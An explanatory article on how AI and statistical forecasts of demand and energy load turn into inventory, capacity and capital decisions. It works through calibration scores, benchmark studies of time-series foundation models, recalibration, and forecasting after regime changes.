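# When AI forecasts drive investment and planning decisions inside organizations

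## How a machine forecast becomes a spending decision

Organizations spend money before the need arises. A supermarket orders bread before its customers arrive, and a power company buys transformers years before customers use the electricity that will pass through them. These decisions depend on predictions, which software now often makes. A machine forecast is a computer model's prediction, based on past data, of a quantity such as sales, prices, credit losses or electricity load.

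Organizations turn forecasts into spending through a series of steps that are much the same in a shop and in a utility. A model takes in data and produces a forecast distribution, which gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of one number. People look at the distribution and may adjust it. A decision rule then turns the forecast into a quantity, such as units to order, megawatts to build, or dollars to lend, and the organization commits the money. Later, it records the outcome and adds it to the data for the next forecast. Errors can enter at any step, so a sound forecast can still lead to a bad spending decision.

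### One product, from sales records to the clearance shelf

A hypothetical retailer sells one model of electric fan each summer. It buys each fan for $20 and sells it for $40. Any fans left in September sell for $15 each. The retailer must place its order with the factory by March and cannot change it afterwards.

In February the planning team pulls together four years of weekly fan sales, with prices, promotions and temperatures. Two summers ago the fans sold out in July, so that year's sales total is lower than the number of people who wanted one. Unless someone also kept the stock levels, the team can't tell whether low sales came from low demand or a lack of stock.

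The model estimates how fan sales have varied with season, price and heat, and uses this to forecast demand for the coming summer. Its median forecast is 1,000 fans, with a 10% chance that demand falls below 700 and a 10% chance that it exceeds 1,400. Planners describe a forecast distribution like this by its quantiles. A quantile is the value that, according to the forecast, the outcome has a given probability of staying below. Here, the 80% quantile is 1,250 fans. If the team had asked only for a point forecast, a single best guess, it would have received the figure 1,000 with no indication of how far off that might be.

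The buyer then considers a fact missing from the file, that a rival store across town has closed, so she raises every figure by 10%. This moves the 80% quantile to 1,375. A systematic adjustment like this that managers make to a model's output is called an overlay.

The retailer then applies a decision rule to choose the order size. An unsold fan loses it $5, and a missed sale loses it $20 of profit. Running short costs four times as much as running over, so an order at the middle of the distribution would be too small. The right probability level, called the critical ratio, is 20 / (20 + 5), or 80%. At that level, the retailer orders 1,375 fans and commits $27,500. The commitment is partly irreversible, because a fan that doesn't sell at full price brings back only $15 of its $20 cost.

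The summer is cool. Customers buy 900 fans, and the remaining 475 go to clearance at a loss of $2,375. The loss would have been $625 smaller if the buyer had not added 10% to the order. The 900 sales go into the file for next year.

The outcome of 900 is well inside the range from 700 to 1,400, so it doesn't show that the model or the buyer failed. A forecast that gives cool summers a fair probability should sometimes be followed by a cool summer. One season of one product is almost no evidence of whether the probabilities were right.

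### What a 90% range promises

Two quantiles make a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. For example, the 5% and 95% quantiles enclose a 90% interval. Calibration is how closely those stated probabilities match how often outcomes actually fall within the ranges.

Suppose the retailer forecasts 400 products for the same week and attaches a 90% range to each. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 360 outcomes fall inside their ranges and 40 outside, with roughly 20 of those above the top. If only 290 fall inside, coverage, the share of outcomes that land within the range, is 72.5%, and the ranges were too narrow. If the 110 misses split evenly, demand exceeded the highest level the planners had prepared for on 55 products instead of 20. The planners would have to count outcomes to tell the two sets of forecasts apart, because both would have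 looked equally trustworthy beforehand.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could ignore its inputs and always predict the overall spread of a series. For the fans, that would mean the same wide range in January and in June. Over a whole year, the range would contain the actual figure in the right share of weeks, but a buyer could not use it to decide how many fans to order. Sharpness is the narrowness of the range, and planners want the range as narrow as possible without losing coverage.

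A calibration record is useful only to the extent that the future resembles the past. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, after which old patterns no longer describe what comes next. The closing of the rival store might be a regime change, but the cool summer was not, because the forecast distribution allowed for it.

### Demand, capacity and capital

The fan order is a demand decision, which determines how much of something to have on hand. Capacity decisions determine how much a firm will be able to make, store or carry, for instance how many warehouse bays or generators it needs. Capital decisions determine where long-term money goes, such as whether to build a plant in a new region.

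| Decision | Forecast looks ahead | How often the firm decides | Way back from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Days to months | Daily or weekly, often for thousands of items | Mark down, order less next time |
| Capacity | Months to years | A few times a year or less | Sublet, or run half empty |
| Capital | Years | A few times a decade | Sell at a loss or write off |

Planning horizons within the energy industry can range from minutes to years. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) describes users of energy forecasts, including companies that must keep their purchases and sales of electricity in balance and look from 15 minutes to a day ahead. *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher* (2026) quotes an employee on long-term planning: "We make a plan for 2036." Another participant spoke of strategic forecasts of changes in an electricity distribution network's operating environment.

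An organization needs many repetitions to find out how good its forecasts are. The retailer with 400 ranges a week collects over 20,000 outcomes a year, so it will soon notice if its 90% ranges contain only 72% of them. A company that builds ten plants in twenty years has ten outcomes. If its 90% ranges really cover only 80%, there is still a 38% chance that at least nine of the ten outcomes fall inside them, which would make the ranges look accurate. By the time all ten outcomes are known, the model used for the first plant will be long out of use.

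Making many similar decisions also lets forecast errors cancel, as when a retailer orders too many fans but too few heaters. This works only if the errors are independent. Zillow, the American property website, bought thousands of houses, but its price forecasts could be wrong in the same direction on all of them at once.

Forecast errors last longer when a decision is expensive to reverse. A 20% error in a weekly order is over in a week or two, but the same error in the size of a plant lasts as long as the plant does. When reversal is expensive, there can be value in waiting until more is known (the option value of waiting), which a weekly fan order hardly has. Firms can therefore test their forecasts best on decisions where mistakes are cheap. Research also leans toward these decisions. Obermeier and colleagues, for example, concentrate on short-term forecasting for daily operations, and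 good results there are weak evidence about a plan for 2036.

### The kinds of model in use

Classical statistical models use a single series and a few estimated numbers. ARIMA, the best known, predicts the next value as a weighted combination of recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after removing the trend. Exponential smoothing averages past values, giving less weight to older ones. These models need little computing power, and an analyst can explain on one page why the forecast went up. On a short, regular series, it is often hard to find a more accurate method.

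Machine-learning models that a company trains on its own data can use far more information. The most common ones combine many decision trees, each of which splits the data with a series of questions such as "is this a holiday week?" and "is the price under $35?". A random forest averages many trees grown separately. Gradient boosting, used in the popular program XGBoost, adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such methods did very well in the M5 competition, a contest in forecasting retail sales. Neural networks can be more accurate when the history is long. On six years of hourly Belgian electricity prices, according to a comparison that Obermeier and colleagues cite, a neural network had an average percentage error of 12.3%, against 13.7% or more for boosted trees. With all these models, someone has to collect a long history, choose the inputs and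 retrain the model when conditions shift, and a new site, such as a solar park that opened last month, has no history to train on.

Time-series foundation models are meant to remove that labor. A developer pretrains one large model on many series from different fields. The model cuts each series into short patches, such as 32 time steps, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and learns patterns by filling in patches the developer has hidden. A user then supplies the recent past of a new series and receives a forecast without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The forecast is usually a distribution. Some models predict a set of quantiles directly, as Adler and colleagues explain, and others predict the parameters of a probability curve. Some models also accept outside information such as weather forecasts and holidays.

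Obermeier and colleagues compared the approaches on 54 energy datasets. The foundation model Chronos-2 had the lowest median error, 0.472 on a scale that adjusts for the size of each series, and TiRex-2, another foundation model, had 0.474. XGBoost reached 0.611 and random forest 0.696, even though both had trained on the full history of every series and the foundation models had seen none of it in training. By contrast, an earlier study by Hornek and colleagues found that purpose-built models consistently beat zero-shot foundation models on electricity prices in five European markets. Hornek and colleagues gave the foundation models no outside information, which may explain much of the difference, since the newer results are best when the models have it.

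Language models, the technology behind chat assistants, learn mainly from text. They are closely related to some forecasting models. The first Chronos, from 2024, was a language-model design with only small changes that read scaled and rounded numbers in place of words. In planning, a language model can write and run the code for any of the other kinds of forecast, or read a trade report and suggest an adjustment. It can also estimate the probability of a one-off event with no past data series, such as a regulator approving a plant. Before relying on a language model's 90% ranges, a planner needs to count how often actual outcomes fell inside them, as with any other forecast.

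### How many firms plan this way

Statistical agencies ask firms whether they use artificial intelligence and for what. Some of the uses they ask about are close to using machine forecasts in spending decisions, but no official survey covers that directly.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey with a response rate of around 10%. From November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some business function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Of the firms that used AI, 45% used it in strategy and business development, or about 8% of all firms. Distribution, production and sourcing, where firms make most stock and capacity decisions, were among the functions where AI use was least common.

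Canada's figures are similar. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services. Of those, 36.6% used it for data analytics, or about 7% of all businesses. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that, among firms that handle digital data, 32% of large businesses and 6% of sole traders reported using AI for "analysing data or building models".

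These numbers can overstate or understate firms' use of machine forecasts. A firm that reports using AI for "strategy and business development" may mean a chatbot that drafts slides, while a firm whose stock software has run a classical model for fifteen years may well answer that it uses no AI. The wording of the question also changes the total a great deal. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, counted even experimental use and found that about 70% of firms used AI, but only 7% of all firms called their use significant.

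BARC, an analyst firm that surveys the planning-software market every year, reports that the share of companies using AI for predictive planning and forecasting rose from 11% to 27% within twelve months. Its 804 respondents were answering a survey about planning software, so they are probably further along in adopting AI than the average firm. Finance departments still do much of this work by hand. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, AFP (2025), 96% of financial planners used spreadsheets, and 61% named unreliable data as an obstacle. A spreadsheet plan usually has one cell for next year's sales, so planners tend to reduce a forecast distribution to a single number.

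Few firms let AI make decisions without human involvement. Only 5% of British businesses that use AI told the UK government they have tools that do this, though some may not count an automatic reorder as a decision. In Canada, the share of AI-using businesses with AI-based decision systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year, or from under 1% to between 2% and 3% of all businesses.

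## How calibration is measured and how well current models do

The simplest test of forecast ranges is to count how many outcomes land inside them, as the fan retailer could do for its 400 products. Researchers who compare models also want to know how wide the ranges are and how far outside them the misses fall, so they use several scores. Two large studies of time-series foundation models reach different conclusions about whether planners can trust the ranges, and much of the difference comes from how they add up the errors.

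### The scores

Pinball loss measures the error of a single quantile forecast. Here q is the level of the quantile (0.9 for the 90% quantile), f is the forecast and y is the outcome.

- If y is above f, the loss is q × (y − f).
- If y is at or below f, the loss is (1 − q) × (f − y).

At the 90% level, each unit of demand above the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss and each unit below adds 0.1. A model that minimizes this loss therefore forecasts a figure that demand exceeds about one time in ten. The same formula applies when planners choose an order quantity, because running short and running over also cost the retailer different amounts per unit.

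The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the idea to the whole distribution. It averages the pinball loss over all levels and doubles the result. Many models output only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so researchers usually approximate the score:

CRPS ≈ 2 × (sum of the pinball losses ÷ number of quantiles)

The doubling puts the score in the units of the forecast. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome. The nine-quantile version leaves out the outer tails, so it gives a planner little information about the worst 1% of cases.

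The fan model gave quantiles of 700, 1,000 and 1,400, and customers bought 900 fans. With only these three quantiles, the calculation is short.

| Quantile | Forecast | Outcome minus forecast | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | +200 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | −100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 1,400 | −500 | 0.1 | 50 |

The average loss is 40, so the CRPS is about 80 fans. A single-number forecast of 1,000 would have scored 100. A narrower range lowers the score if demand falls inside it but raises the score if demand falls outside. A rival model with the same median but a narrower range, from 850 to 1,150, would have scored 53. If customers had wanted only 600 fans, the rival would have scored 320 and the original 247.

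Interval width, which measures only sharpness, is the upper quantile minus the lower one (700 fans in this example), averaged over many forecasts. Adler and colleagues divide it by the spread of the actual data to compare series of different sizes.

Probabilistic calibration error ignores width and looks only at frequencies:

calibration error = average over levels of | q − share of outcomes at or below the q quantile |

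Suppose that, of the retailer's 400 products, 68 (17%) sell no more than their 10% quantile, 212 (53%) no more than their median and 328 (82%) no more than their 90% quantile. The gaps are 7, 3 and 8 percentage points, which average 6, so the calibration error is 0.06. The error can range from 0, which is perfect, to 0.5. As a loose guide, Adler and colleagues treat values under 0.05 as much better calibrated than values above 0.15. The 80% ranges held 260 of the 400 outcomes, or 65%. Coverage below the stated level, as here, means the forecasts are overconfident, and coverage above it means they are underconfident.

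Planners should check the coverage of individual quantiles as well as ranges. If 5% of outcomes fall below an 80% range and 15% fall above it, the range's coverage is exactly 80%, but a buyer who orders at its upper end, the 90% quantile, runs short 15% of the time instead of 10%. For this reason *t0* (2026), which presents a foundation model of that name, reports coverage for both quantiles and ranges.

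### Why a good score can come with bad ranges

Pinball loss and CRPS combine accuracy, sharpness and calibration in one number, so a model can score well overall while being badly calibrated. For example, a model that predicts every outcome exactly and gives that figure for all nine quantiles has a pinball loss of zero. But every outcome is at or below all nine quantiles, so its calibration error is 0.5 even though its forecasts are perfect.

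Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Pinball Loss* that for any model with perfect average calibration on a finite dataset, there is another model with lower pinball loss at every quantile level and worse calibration. In their simulated example, a neural network trained on pinball loss kept lowering its loss on test data while its calibration got worse, and its predicted ranges ended up narrower than the true noise. They argue that pinball loss balances calibration and sharpness arbitrarily, and that flexible models can tilt this balance heavily toward sharpness.

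The problem also affects comparisons between real models. On blood-glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found that ARIMA, the classical method, had the best score on a scaled form of pinball loss, 56.3 against 56.6 for the foundation model TiRex. But ARIMA's calibration error was 0.141, compared with 0.031 for TiRex. ARIMA's score stayed low because its median forecasts were nearly as accurate as TiRex's, even though its ranges were about twice as wide. Ranges that should have contained half the outcomes on average contained 78%. A warehouse that planned its inventory with ranges like these would hold extra stock for swings in demand that rarely happen.

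Ranking models by calibration alone doesn't work. *A Deep Learning Framework for Quantile Demand Forecasting in E-commerce* (2026), which includes tests on two online grocery platforms of the Chinese company Meituan, describes a comparison in which the model with the best calibration had the least sharp forecasts.

### Evidence that foundation models are well calibrated

Adler and colleagues compared five zero-shot foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong) with ARIMA and with N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each dataset. Each model forecast 64 steps ahead, and the researchers computed calibration error over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%.

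| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Reported crime, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

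Outside the patents data, the foundation models scored near or below 0.05 almost everywhere and beat both baselines. They were not overconfident as a group, and some were slightly too cautious. ARIMA and N-BEATS gave ranges that were far too wide on the same five datasets. On shop sales, the foundation models' ranges were about a quarter as wide as the overall spread of sales, compared with 0.64 for ARIMA, so their advantage there did not come from vague forecasts. Adler and colleagues suggest that the foundation models are well calibrated because they learn by minimizing pinball loss, which penalizes bad quantiles directly. Image and text models, which are often overconfident, learn from losses that do not.

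The shop sales come from the M5 competition. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) describes the data as daily sales of 3,049 Walmart items in ten stores from 2011 to 2016. The leading entries used LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. The M5 data are now a common test set, so a pretrained model may have been trained on them. Moirai 2.0 and YingLong were, but they had the highest calibration errors of the five models on those sales. A bigger limitation for buyers is that Adler and colleagues added the items up into 70 series, one for each department in each store. Buyers order individual items, whose sales are less smooth than department totals.

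The patents dataset deserves extra weight because it is the only one of the six that tested forecasts years ahead, which a firm needs when deciding whether to build a plant. Its counts are monthly, so 64 steps ahead is more than five years. All seven models were overconfident on it, and the foundation models had no clear advantage over ARIMA.

Long forecasts also cause calibration problems on higher-frequency data. Several of these models can predict only a limited number of steps in one pass. To forecast further, they treat their own predictions as real data and forecast again, which hides some of the uncertainty. When Adler and colleagues asked for 256 steps, every model that did this was overconfident. The overconfidence shrank when the model predicted more steps per pass, or when it continued from many random sample paths instead of a few fixed ones. TiRex and YingLong, which do not need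 to feed predictions back, tended to be better calibrated.

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found a similar pattern on second-by-second traffic counts at a road junction in Romania. Ten seconds ahead, the 80% ranges of TimesFM and Moirai were almost perfectly calibrated. At 1,800 seconds, TimesFM's ranges held only about 7% of outcomes and Moirai's about 24%. The coverage of Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 percentage points of 80% throughout. The recording lasts only about two hours and has room for just two test windows of the longest kind, so the exact figures are weak evidence, but the gap between the models is too large to dismiss.

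### Errors that cancel in the average

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers 14 models and 55 combinations of data source and time interval from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with data on energy, traffic, sales, finance and other fields. The study's main contribution is a set of increasingly strict ways to add up calibration errors.

Suppose a store forecasts daily demand for the coming week, and 90% of Monday's outcomes but only 70% of Sunday's fall below the 80% quantile forecast. Monday's stock is then too high and Sunday's too low. Pooled error is still zero, because 80% of the two days' combined outcomes fall below the forecast. Step error is 10 points, because it averages the size of each day's error.

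To calculate conditional error, the researchers also group forecasts in which the model predicted a similar value for a given quantile, then check how often outcomes fell below it. This can reveal errors that cancel within a step. For example, a model might set its 90% quantile too low whenever it expects a quiet day and too high whenever it expects a busy one. Pooled error can never exceed step error, and step error can never exceed conditional error, because each stricter measure removes one way for errors in opposite directions to cancel.

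| Model | Pooled error | Step error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Across all models and datasets, step error was 40% higher than pooled error on average. Some of that is sampling noise, because coverage at a single step is based on fewer outcomes and varies even for a perfectly calibrated model. But in 82% of the model and dataset pairs that could be tested, the steps differed by more than chance would produce.

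Individual cases can be much worse than these averages. Sundial's 80% ranges held only 40% of outcomes across the benchmark. Chronos-2 is a much better model, but its 90% ranges held only 77% of outcomes on daily traffic speeds in Seattle. On hourly speeds from the same city, the small version of Moirai had a pooled error of 0.008, which looks close to perfect, but its coverage was off by as much as 38 points at particular hours of the day. Someone using those ranges to plan for a particular hour would face the full error for that hour.

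Value-dependent errors tend to appear when the forecast is extreme, which is often when a planner most needs it. When the small Moirai model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When a small version of the first Chronos predicted congestion, 29% of actual speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models looked well calibrated on the pooled measure. Across several datasets, models predicted higher highs and lower lows than actually occurred.

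Coverage errors can also cancel out over time or between types of series. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026), coverage of three foundation models' 80% ranges for daily bike rentals dropped below 60% in some periods. In the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), 80% ranges from Google's TimesFM-3 had average coverage between 80% and 83% at every length of history, but coverage in individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%.

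Error was also higher at longer forecast horizons. Across 21 configurations with short, medium and long forecasting tasks, step error rose from 0.073 on the short tasks to 0.144 on the long ones, and the error at the worst step rose from 0.130 to 0.297.

A good forecast can look badly calibrated when most of the values are zero, as with products that sell nothing on most days. If a model correctly predicts zero at several quantiles, every zero outcome counts as at or below all of them, and coverage comes out far above the stated levels. This is part of the reason the conditional errors are very large in the benchmark's car-parts data, where 79% of the values are zero. A retailer with thousands of slow-moving items should measure those items separately before concluding that the model is at fault.

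### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies have similar results on the measure they share. Across all six datasets of Adler and colleagues, including patents, the average calibration error is 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt. The pooled errors for the same two models on the 55 configurations are 0.050 and 0.051, although most of those data are different.

Adler and colleagues found that foundation models were better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS on most of their data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* has no such baselines. It measures how much error remains and adds the stricter measures, on which every model does worse. It also includes weaker models, the original Chronos (in two sizes) and Sundial, which have pooled errors between 0.10 and 0.15. The five models in the earlier study all predict quantiles directly, and most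 have lower errors.

However, when Adler and colleagues plotted calibration against forecast distance, the foundation models' error on reviews, shop sales and crime stayed near or below 0.05 even 64 steps out. Planners have fair evidence for choosing a foundation model over ARIMA, but little reason to assume that its 90% range will hold 90% of outcomes on Sundays or on days when it expects a peak.

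Both studies check the range for each future step separately, but many buyers need a range for the total over several steps, which neither study measures. For example, a buyer who orders once for the whole week needs a range for the week's total. The daily ranges don't determine that range, because it also depends on whether a strong Monday tends to come with a strong Tuesday.

### A test on homes in Erbil

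Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, tested 24 forecasting set-ups on 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The foundation models had almost certainly not been trained on these homes' data, which a research team published in 2026. Each set-up made 54,720 forecasts, up to 30 days ahead from 48 weekly starting dates. The set-ups used only information from before each starting date, except that some also received recorded weather.

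| Set-up, first seven days | Coverage of 80% range | Average width (kWh) | Average error (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 78% | 16.7 | 5.53 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 81% | 17.6 | 5.52 |
| Exponential smoothing | 82% | 18.9 | 5.60 |
| XGBoost | 74% | 16.7 | 5.65 |
| Same weekday last week | 86% | 25.7 | 7.05 |

Over all 30 days, coverage for the foundation models and for a combination of several methods stayed between 73% and 84%, close to the intended 80%. XGBoost again shows that an accurate model can be poorly calibrated. Its average error was lower than that of any neural network Neupane trained from scratch, but it ranked only fifteenth of 24 on CRPS because its ranges were too narrow. Neupane built those ranges from XGBoost's recent errors, a common method that works only if future errors are about as large as past ones.

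The forecasts were well calibrated but not precise. A typical home in the study used about 21 kWh a day in 2024, and the foundation models' ranges were about 17 kWh wide. That may be the best anyone can do for one home, since nobody can predict a visiting relative from past meter readings. The ranges also didn't account for the start of the heating season. Every set-up missed it, and the combined forecast's scaled error rose from 0.49 to 1.17 over the week from November 24 to December 1, 2024. The study covers one city and one test year, and Neupane found signs that the weather record repeats a single year's readings, so the study can't show how much weather data would have helped.

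### Correcting the ranges afterwards

A firm can improve a model's ranges without retraining it. The method, recalibration, uses the model's own track record.

1. Set aside some past forecasts along with what happened.
2. For each stated level, count the share of outcomes at or below the quantile.
3. Fit a curve from stated level to observed share, with the condition that it never falls as the level rises. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
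4. For each new forecast, read the curve backwards. To get a real 95% quantile, find the stated level below which 95% of past outcomes fell, and use the model's quantile at that level.

On the daily Seattle traffic data, replacing the 5% and 95% quantiles of Chronos-2 with its 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles raised coverage of the 90% range on later days from 77% to 91%.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports a test of recalibration on 42 configurations, with curves fitted on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested on the rest. Pooled error fell by 37%, step error by 19% and conditional error by 15%. The models with the worst pooled errors improved most. Pooled error fell by 51% to 62% for Sundial, the original Chronos and TimesFM, and by 9% to 24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. Step error did not improve in 38% of the model and dataset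 pairs.

The gains shrink because a single curve moves every step in the same direction. For the store whose 80% quantile covers 90% of Mondays and 70% of Sundays, a higher level fixes Sunday's coverage but leaves Monday's at 90% or pushes it up. At best, Sunday's error disappears, Monday's stays at 10 points, and the average falls from 10 points to 5. The researchers proved that, in general, no single curve can bring step error below half the original gap between step error and pooled error.

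The proof uses two sums: the excess coverage over all steps that have too much, and the missing coverage over all steps that have too little. The gap between step error and pooled error is twice the smaller sum, divided by the number of steps. Raising the level can't reduce the excess, and lowering it can't reduce the shortfall, so at least the smaller sum always remains.

Recalibration can increase error on the stricter measures. On the hourly Seattle speeds, it raised the small Moirai model's step error from 0.105 to 0.117. The researchers also constructed an artificial case in which every curve that removes the pooled error raises conditional error by almost 0.5. The effect was much milder on real data, where the value-dependent part of the error hardly changed. For the pollution forecasts, it went from 0.041 to 0.038.

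The obvious remedy is to fit a separate curve for each forecast step, or for quiet and busy days, but each curve needs its own history. On datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, the gap between conditional and step error averaged 0.063, of which 0.043 was noise. A firm with thousands of products may have enough outcomes to fit several curves, but one that forecasts the load on a single substation each month will not.

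Extreme quantiles need extra care. When the researchers fitted the isotonic curve only on levels from 10% to 90% and applied it to the 99% quantile, the average error doubled from 0.053 to 0.106. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve that can extend past the data, cut the error to 0.027. Hospitals and grid operators work at these levels because running short is very expensive for them.

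The researchers also repeated the trial with calibration forecasts drawn at random from the whole period, and pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%. Random windows are mixed in among the test windows, so the curve is fitted to the same conditions it is tested on. A firm can fit a curve only on the past, so the 37% is the fairer guide to what it would gain. Some newer methods keep adjusting the ranges as each outcome arrives, which helps when errors change over time.

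## Forecasting when conditions change

A recalibration curve corrects a model's ranges only if future errors resemble the past errors used to fit it. When conditions change, errors can grow several times larger within days, and no curve fitted beforehand accounts for that. How long a firm has to work with bad forecasts depends mostly on what changed and how soon the outcomes are known.

### Three kinds of change

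Sometimes a model's inputs change while their relation to the outcome stays the same. Statisticians call inputs covariates and this change covariate shift (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*). A summer with more hot weeks than usual does little harm to forecasts if the model's data already contain many hot weeks. Problems start when an input falls outside the range of the past data. If the fan retailer's hottest recorded week was 33°C and the next reaches 39°C, a decision-tree model such as XGBoost forecasts roughly what it would for 33°C, because it has no splits above the hottest week in its data. A linear model extends its line to 39°C, which may be right or badly wrong.

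In concept shift, the same inputs lead to a different outcome than before. If many of the retailer's customers begin working from home, the retailer sells more fans on each hot day than it used to. The forecasts are then too low on hot days and about right on cool ones, but the inputs don't reveal the problem because the temperatures look ordinary.

In a level shift, the whole series jumps to a new level and stays there, as fan sales might after the rival store closes. Strictly, this is a simple case of concept shift, because the same week with the same weather now brings more sales. It is easier to repair, since a model that uses recent sales as an input will adjust to the new level by itself.

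Real events mix these changes. *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19* (2021) examined a machine-learning system that priced an international airline's add-on products. When the pandemic began, the usual pattern of days between booking request and departure changed. The researchers also had to ask whether customers who booked equally far ahead now behaved differently. The answer affects the remedy, because old data remain useful if only the inputs have changed but can mislead if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

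Old data sometimes include periods that resemble the new conditions. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) added extra weekend data from before the stay-at-home orders to the training set, because people at home on weekends use electricity somewhat as they do in a lockdown. This improved the forecasts when the pandemic hit.

### One jump, week by week

Suppose a warehouse ships about 100 pallets a week and forecasts by exponential smoothing, so each new forecast is the old forecast plus 0.3 times the latest error. For an 80% range, the planner takes the typical size of the last ten errors (the square root of their average square) and multiplies it by 1.28, the right factor if the errors follow a bell curve. In steady weeks the typical error is 5 pallets, so the range is the forecast plus or minus 6.4 pallets.

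Then a large customer signs up, and shipments jump to 150 a week. The table leaves out the ordinary ups and downs after the jump to make the lag easier to see.

| Week after the jump | Forecast | 80% range | Pallets shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94–106 | 150 |
| 2 | 115 | 94–136 | 150 |
| 3 | 126 | 100–151 | 150 |
| 6 | 142 | 113–170 | 150 |
| 10 | 148 | 120–176 | 150 |
| 12 | 149 | 129–169 | 150 |

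The range is too narrow at first because the ten errors behind it all come from the old conditions. By week 10 the forecast has nearly caught up, but the range is 57 pallets wide when about 13 would be enough. The error of 50 from the first week stays in the ten-week record until week 12. A planner who books trucks up to the top of the range is 44 pallets short in week 1 and books space for 26 too many in week 10.

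With a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the forecast adapts faster, reaching 140 in week 2 and 148 in week 3. But on a steady series with random ups and downs, its typical error is about 19% larger because it follows each random movement more closely. If the 150 had been a single unusual week, the forecast would have been 140 for a week that came in at 100. After one week of data, no forecasting method can tell a lasting jump from a one-week spike, but a salesperson who knows about the new contract can.

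### TimesFM-3 on simulated breaks

Google released TimesFM-3 on August 31, 2026, and *Foundation or Formula?* compared it with classical methods on 7,200 artificial series. The researchers generated the series from nine known formulas, so the model could not have memorized them. Each series had a history of 24 to 200 points, and the researchers forecast its next 12 steps. The share of outcomes that fell within TimesFM-3's 80% ranges was close to 80% on average but far from 80% in some scenarios.

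One of the nine formulas contains a structural break, in which the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of the noise. The jump comes 70% of the way through the history, so a series of 96 points has about 29 points at the new level. The classical methods' 80% ranges contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes because, as in the warehouse, the jump had inflated their estimate of normal variation. TimesFM-3's ranges contained 83% to 89% and were about half as wide. They also scored best at every history length on a measure that rewards narrow ranges and penalizes misses. A firm that stocks to the top of the range would have needed much less safety stock with TimesFM-3's ranges.

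A simulated break of this kind shows how a model recovers, but not how it performs in the first weeks, when the most damage occurs. The researchers put the jump inside the history because no method can forecast a break that hasn't happened. Their break is also a single large step with nothing else changing. In a real break, the level may drift for months and partly return, and the daily pattern may change as well. TimesFM-3's training data also included artificial series with level shifts, so the model may have trained on this same pattern, an effect the researchers could not measure.

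TimesFM-3 had an average scaled error of 0.607 on 101 monthly US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after its documented training data end. Automatically chosen ARIMA models had an average of 0.540, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because it extended recent movements far beyond what followed, as it did with the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

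Forecasts of growth that levels off had larger errors over longer horizons. On simulated series that had already leveled off near 200, TimesFM-3 and two other foundation models forecast a decline. TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128 by step 48, or four years ahead in monthly data. Its scaled error over those steps was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last observed value. A company that sized a plant on that forecast would have built it about a third too small.

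### Electricity demand after the lockdowns

The pandemic changed conditions for many forecasters at once. Electricity use in Spain and Italy fell by more than 20% in the spring of 2020, according to Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, write that errors in well-calibrated demand models grew to several times their usual size. They want benchmarks to include stress scenarios based on such events, because average error on ordinary data does not reveal this weakness.

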